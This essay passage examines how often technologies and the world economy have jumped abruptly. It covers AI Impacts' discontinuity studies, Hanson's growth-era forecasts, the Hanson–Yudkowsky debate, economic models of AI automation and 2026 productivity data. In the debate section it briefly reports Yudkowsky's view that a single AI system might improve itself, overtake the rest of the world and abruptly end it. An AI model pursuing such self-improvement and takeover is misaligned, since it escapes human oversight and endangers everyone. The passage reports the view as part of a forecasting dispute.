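The choice of measures also raises the count. Four of the ten large events came from three measures of speed across the Atlantic, a crossing that a new vehicle or cable either can or can't make. The two telegraph jumps are for a message of 140 characters, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship than by the first cable. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, counting unclear ones, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Engineers can push one feature a long way if they sacrifice others. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled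 Paris from 75 miles away, reached a record altitude but fired a small shell with poor accuracy.

Sempere tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, which nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. After reading mostly Wikipedia articles, Sempere judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the jumps or possible jumps looked big, which is 24% of the list. Sempere guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests for large and robust jumps, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10%.

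A researcher from AI Impacts replied in the comments that this estimate was reasonable but might be too high. AI Impacts had studied eight of the fifty technologies. Sempere had rated seven of them as big, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three of those seven, more than the third that Sempere assumed. But some of the fifty are whole fields, such as robotics, and a field counts if any technology within it jumped. If a field contains ten technologies, each with an independent 1% chance of a jump, the field has a chance of nearly 10%. Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to conclude much from.

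Some of Sempere's big cases, such as the first aeroplanes, are beginnings rather than leaps in an existing record. AI Impacts treats these separately, since every measure that starts at zero must rise above zero at some point. The 10% figure is a reasonable guess for a broad field over its whole history, but the chance must be far lower for a particular measure in a particular decade.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses AI Impacts' results to support the assumption that AI's general abilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, though not necessarily with time. It expects few jumps where many people work hard on one measure, for a reason similar to Hanson's point about tractors. A breakthrough in one part of a problem is held back by the other parts, and if the parts can replace one another, their separate gains average out.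 The liners fit this argument, since their owners competed for a speed title and the record rose in small steps. But only three of AI Impacts' measures came close to the overall value of a technology. None of the three had a jump, and all had poor data.

More recent evidence about AI supports the same conclusion. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) describes MIT research on thousands of work tasks, in which AI's abilities rose quickly but steadily.

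### Smaller steps in much larger datasets

Two studies from 2026 looked at far more records, including many small improvements. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) covers 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks, from raising the temperature at which materials superconduct to winning data-science competitions. In all nine fields studied, records came in bursts separated by long waits. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take.

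The number of records in the data fell between the predictions of two simple rules. In the first, every attempt is an independent random guess, so the *n*th attempt has a 1/*n* chance of being the best so far. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 attempts then adds only about 0.7 of a record on average. In the second, every attempt has the same chance of beating the current best, so doubling the number of attempts doubles the expected number of records.

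Yin and Wang reproduce the bursts with a model in which some attempts start from scratch and others try to improve one part of the current best solution. Success with one part moves the search to the next, where improvement may be easier, so one record tends to lead to another. Because the model's rules never change, bursts and long plateaus are not enough to show that a technology has entered a new era. However, the study measures waits in attempts rather than years, and it counts a tiny improvement as much as the jump to 93 degrees.

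In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) measured the size of improvements using catalogue records for 1.74 million electronic components. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the speed of a memory chip, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of products reached. They counted an advance when this level improved by more than about 26% between one observation and the next. Of 63 runs of advances, 49 lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average, compared with a third under steady growth.

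These figures exaggerate how jumpy progress is. Steady improvement of 20% a year would never count as an advance, and because each period starts with an advance, its first year always shows a large gain. Still, the results show that many components improve in steps, most far too small to count as large jumps in AI Impacts' sense.

M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the steps, using 204 capabilities. An advance occurred in about 11% of the yearly observations. Their simpler model used only the history of the best products. Adding twenty facts about the market, such as the number of products and the competition between manufacturers, made its forecasts worse.

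## How rare such discontinuities are, and what so few cases can predict

Researchers can look for sudden jumps in thousands of technologies, but farming and industry are the only two well-known cases of a lasting jump in the growth rate of the whole world economy. Hanson still bases a forecast on them because he thinks it would be foolish to ignore the patterns they share.

### Which changes to count

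Even Hanson's own count varies. The IEEE Spectrum article treats farming and industry as singularities and speculates about two earlier ones, which would make five eras, marked by the growth of the universe, animal brains, hunting, farming and industry. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, quotes a different list of Hanson's with "perhaps four" singularities: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming and industry.

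The earliest eras are hard to compare with the later ones because their growth is measured in a different quantity. In his 2000 paper, Hanson estimates that the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, or 16 times in 550 million years. He concedes that brain size "does not translate very directly into world product". A researcher who can pick a new quantity for each era will probably always find one that grew steadily. The mass of the largest animals doubled every 70 million years, so using it instead of brain size would have given 8 doublings rather than 16.

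Critics ask why the list leaves out sexual reproduction, multicellular life, the first tools and writing. All of these changed what came after them, and with good enough data they might look as abrupt as the rise of industry. The usual reply is that none of them shows up in the growth figures. But Hanson's series has only two points before 10,000 BC, so it could hardly show the first tools, and it doesn't cover the time before humans at all.

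Settling the count requires a rule with one quantity, a minimum change and a time limit. For example, the growth rate of world output might have to rise at least tenfold within one doubling time of the old economy, and stay that high. Farming and industry both qualify in Hanson's joined model. In his four-term sum, growth speeds up about 15-fold around 1730 and fourfold around 1903, so a tenfold threshold gives two cases in all and a threefold threshold gives three. Farming does not qualify if the number of late foragers already doubled every 1,700 years, as Zahid and colleagues estimate, because farming then only about doubled the growth rate. The large acceleration would have come earlier, among foragers, at an unknown date.

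The rule for which changes to include also determines what can be predicted from the count. Someone who includes changes as small as writing might find ten cases instead of two. Those ten cases would be a reason to expect another change about as important as writing, but not another sixty-fold acceleration.

### A rate per year or per doubling

Two transitions in two million years is one per million years, which gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 for the next century. But Hanson's article also counts doublings of output: nine in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far under industry. Two transitions in 26 doublings is a rate of 0.077 per doubling. If the next century holds six doublings, the chance of at least one transition is

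1 − e^(−0.077 × 6) = about 37%

The same two events therefore give answers that differ by a factor of nearly 4,000. Adding the era of brain growth makes the contrast even greater:

| What is counted | Transitions | Span | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since early humans | 2 | 2 million years | 1 in 10,000 |
| Years since early animals | 3 | 550 million years | 1 in 1.8 million |
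| Doublings since early humans | 2 | 26 | 37% |
| Doublings since early animals | 3 | 42 | 35% |

The timing of past transitions is a good reason to prefer doublings to years. If transitions were equally likely in every year, the chance of two both falling in the last 10,000 of two million years would be 1 in 40,000. Measured in doublings, the transitions come after 9 and 16 of the 26, which is about what we would expect from a constant rate per doubling. Economic theory also gives a reason to expect a larger economy to have more chances of discovering a faster way to grow. Still, the even spacing doesn't confirm that doublings are the right unit, because forecasters chose the unit knowing when the transitions happened.

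The rate per doubling is also very uncertain. A rate of 0.01 would produce two or more transitions in 26 doublings only about one time in forty, and a rate of 0.28 would produce two or fewer about as rarely. Across that range, the chance of another transition in the next century runs from 5% to 81%. Averaging over the possible rates still gives a result that depends on how likely each rate seemed beforehand. Two common starting assumptions give 34% and 46%.

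The number of doublings in a century is also uncertain. Six doublings would mean that output doubles about every 17 years. At the 3.1% growth forecast for 2026, output would double only 4.4 times in a century, and the 37% figure would drop to 29%.

### Hanson's forecast

In the article, Hanson assumes that the next transition will resemble the last two. He predicts that growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, so that the world economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But the article gives the current doubling time as fifteen years, and dividing that by 60 to 250 gives about three weeks to three months. The quoted range fits the doubling time of about six years in Hanson's earlier model.

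In Hanson's 2000 paper, the forecast depends even more on the choice of model. With the joined curve, the next doubling time would be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which past acceleration repeats. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". With the four-term sum, which fits the data almost as well, the doubling time could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 4 years. The precision comes from choosing the curve without an extra term around 1730.

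For the date, Hanson compares the number of doublings in each era. Industry has already had ten, more than hunting or farming, so by that standard a new era is "already overdue". If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, like the growth of brains, the article expects the transition around 2075. (Six more doublings of 15 years each would end nearer 2100.)

The change itself would be quick. If it were as gradual as the change to industry, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. Within two more years it might grow a million-fold, or 20 doublings, compared with 17 since farming began. In the blog post *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson also expects the change to take about five years, and writes that past transitions took less than a quarter of an old doubling time. But his own joined curve puts the change to industry at nearly half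 a doubling time, which would now be about ten years.

Hanson's reason for expecting machine intelligence to be the cause does not depend on these patterns. Even an extraordinary advance in manufacturing would do little for the whole economy, because it would mostly make capital cheaper in an industry that accounted for less than a tenth of American output. Replacing human labour would affect the economy more, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

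Machines have replaced workers for centuries without causing such an acceleration. Hanson explains this by picturing tasks as land, with a rising sea covering those that machines do best. Usually the sea covers a few tasks at a time, and the tasks left to humans become more valuable. But if many tasks lie on a wide plateau, a small further rise floods them all. Hanson thought this would happen if people could copy human brains into computers, because the copies would be about as good as people at most tasks.

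Growth would then speed up because factories could make new workers much faster than parents can raise and educate them. The cost of these workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and a growing economy would spend more on improving computers. This argument is independent of any prediction based on the intervals between past transitions, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

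### What two cases say about a third

Two cases aren't enough to establish a law. Calling the eras "phases" or "growth modes" suggests a common mechanism, but farming and industry may have been two important events with different causes.

Even if the accelerations share a common mechanism, two values are a poor guide to the next. Suppose each acceleration is drawn at random from the same distribution. The third is then equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so the chance that it falls between 60 and 250 is only one in three, before allowing for the errors in those two figures.

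The same reasoning applies to the claim that a transition is overdue. If every era's number of doublings comes from the same distribution, the industrial era had a one-in-three chance of having more doublings than both the hunting and farming eras. Its ten doublings, after nine for hunting and seven for farming, are therefore unremarkable. *Phase Transitions and AGI*, an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, puts the typical number at about ten, "give or take a factor of 2". On that estimate, the industrial era could easily have another ten doublings to go, which would take about two centuries at recent growth rates.

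Hanson accepts that the economy may be approaching a limit on its size or growth rate, in which case no faster era is possible. Past cases can't reveal such a limit, because an economy that had not yet reached it would look the same as one with no limit.

Roodman objects that Hanson stops the pattern after one more step. Suppose output doubles ten times in each era and grows 100 times as fast as in the era before. If the industrial era lasts 150 years, the next lasts 18 months, the next five and a half days, and the next about 80 minutes. All the later eras together, however many there are, take less than 18 months and six days. The episodic view then leads to infinite output in finite time, just as continuous acceleration does.

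Hanson answers that it may be unreasonable to expect an endless series of faster eras but reasonable to expect one more. This is sensible, but it needs a reason why limits would stop later eras and not the next one, and two past transitions can't provide one.

### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the transition to advanced AI in a series of blog posts, later collected in a book with a transcript of their 2011 debate. Hanson took what forecasters call the outside view, predicting an event from similar past cases instead of from its own details. He thought the earlier singularities were the similar cases. He warned that people like to use their inside knowledge and so find reasons why the present case is an exception.

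Yudkowsky objected that a pattern may not outlast its causes. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, which was produced by human engineers whose brains all ran at about the same speed. If machines that thought a million times faster took over the design work, he would expect progress to speed up, however long the old trend had lasted, though he declined to say by how much. The same objection applies to the eras of growth, since farming and industry changed what people did without changing how fast they could think.

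One reply was that computers already do much of the work of designing chips, and that each generation of chips needs more help from machines to keep up the same pace because the remaining problems are harder. This is a good reason to doubt that thinking a million times faster would make progress a million times faster, but a weaker reason to expect no acceleration at all.

The outside view also requires someone to choose which past cases are similar to AI. Output might soon double in weeks if AI is like farming and industry, but the forecast is far more modest if it is like electricity or the computer. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, calls the latter general purpose technologies and estimates that past examples raised yearly productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. The growth record can't show which group AI belongs to, so choosing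 between them requires the kind of causal reasoning that Yudkowsky defended.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how concentrated the change would be. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve itself and overtake the rest of the world, while Hanson expected progress to come from many places at once. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that most innovation consists of many small gains, so human-level AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning. Because world output is a total, its history offers little evidence about how concentrated the change would be.

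In the same conversation, Hanson says AI is at least a century away, and perhaps several. This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that the next singularity is overdue and that machine intelligence is its most likely cause.

### Forecasts from economic theory

Some researchers have tried to predict AI's effects from growth models. A report from Open Philanthropy examines whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years, much faster than today but far slower than in Hanson's forecast. According to the report, falling birth rates broke the feedback between people, ideas and output after about 1880. AI could restore it if machines could do people's work, because more output would then pay for more machines.

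According to the report, such growth is plausible but far from certain, and stagnation is also plausible because ideas are getting harder to find and the number of researchers may grow more slowly as population growth declines. In the best survey found for the report, every expert thought growth in income per person was 90% likely to average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the experts were given only twentieth-century growth rates and weren't asked about extreme outcomes.

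*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. It warns against high confidence, partly because the forecast applies models to conditions in which nobody has seen them work.

Much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. Suppose making a product takes two kinds of work in fixed proportions, and each takes half of the workers' time. If machines did one kind instantly, the same workers could make at most twice as much. If machines did nine-tenths of the work, output could rise tenfold. Unlimited growth would require machines to do all of it.

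*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models that build on this idea. In one by Jones and Tonetti, machines can take over tasks in both production and research, but growth stays slower because the tasks are poor substitutes for one another and human labour improves slowly. Another model from 2026 allows a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. It therefore matters which tasks will still need people, and that can't be predicted from the history of farming and industry.

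### Growth figures in late 2026

World output shows no sign of a new era so far. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). At 3.1%, output doubles every 23 years, compared with the 15 years Hanson gave in 2008. Growth differs widely between countries, because war has raised energy costs in some while demand for AI equipment has helped others.

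The IMF also modelled a scenario in which investment in AI pays off especially well. World output in 2029 would then be only 0.6% higher than in the main forecast, according to China National Radio's website (央广网, *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性*, 2026). Spread over three years, that is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year.

Syverson finds that US output per hour of work has risen by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives similar growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the faster rate lasted for a decade, income per person would be 7% higher than at the 2010s rate. But output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, so the recent rate isn't unusual.

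It is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. Growth picked up while investment in AI was still small, and at about the time that Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates. Syverson also compared sectors and found that those that used AI more had a larger increase in their contribution to productivity growth, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Leaving out retail, which improved a great deal while using little AI, more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson admits that dropping a case that doesn't fit is risky.

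*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, finds that a small group of industries accounts for most of the gains and that AI adoption explains little of the shift. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more sceptical. It reports that output per unit of labour and capital combined, adjusted for how hard businesses work their existing staff and equipment, rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5%. But one year is a short period for such a measure, and Syverson finds that the longer acceleration also appears in output per unit of labour and capital combined.

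The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. In Fortune (2026), he describes a move from experiments with AI to "structural utility", but he too wants to see several more periods of sustained growth before calling it a long-term trend.

### Why steady growth doesn't rule out a transition

A transition could already have begun without being visible in total world output. Suppose a new sector makes up 0.05% of world output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. After three years, world output would be growing by about 3.4% a year, which is within the range of the IMF's figures for 2025 to 2027. After seven years the rate would be 7.8%, and after ten years about 30%.

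Official figures may also miss the early gains. To use a new technology well, companies have to train staff and reorganize their work. Statisticians count an office building as output when a company pays employees to put one up, but when it pays them to redesign the company around AI, they usually count the cost and not the result. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first, and later too high, when the company benefits from an investment that nobody recorded. Syverson calls this pattern the productivity J-curve, and his work with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock suggests that the low phase can last well over a decade.

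Because of the J-curve, slow growth is only weak evidence against AI having an effect on the economy. But it isn't evidence for an effect either, since growth would also be slow if AI had little effect.

A year without a transition also hardly changes the estimate based on past cases. At recent rates, it adds about a twentieth of a doubling to the 26 so far, which lowers the estimated chance of a transition per doubling from 7.69% to 7.68%. Another full doubling without a transition would lower it only to 7.4%.

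Some forecasts are consistent with any number of years of normal growth. Yudkowsky, for example, expects world output to stay on trend until advanced AI abruptly ends the world, so growth figures can't test his prediction in advance. They are a better test of Hanson's, because in his account about three years would pass between the first clear departure from normal growth and an economy that doubles every year.
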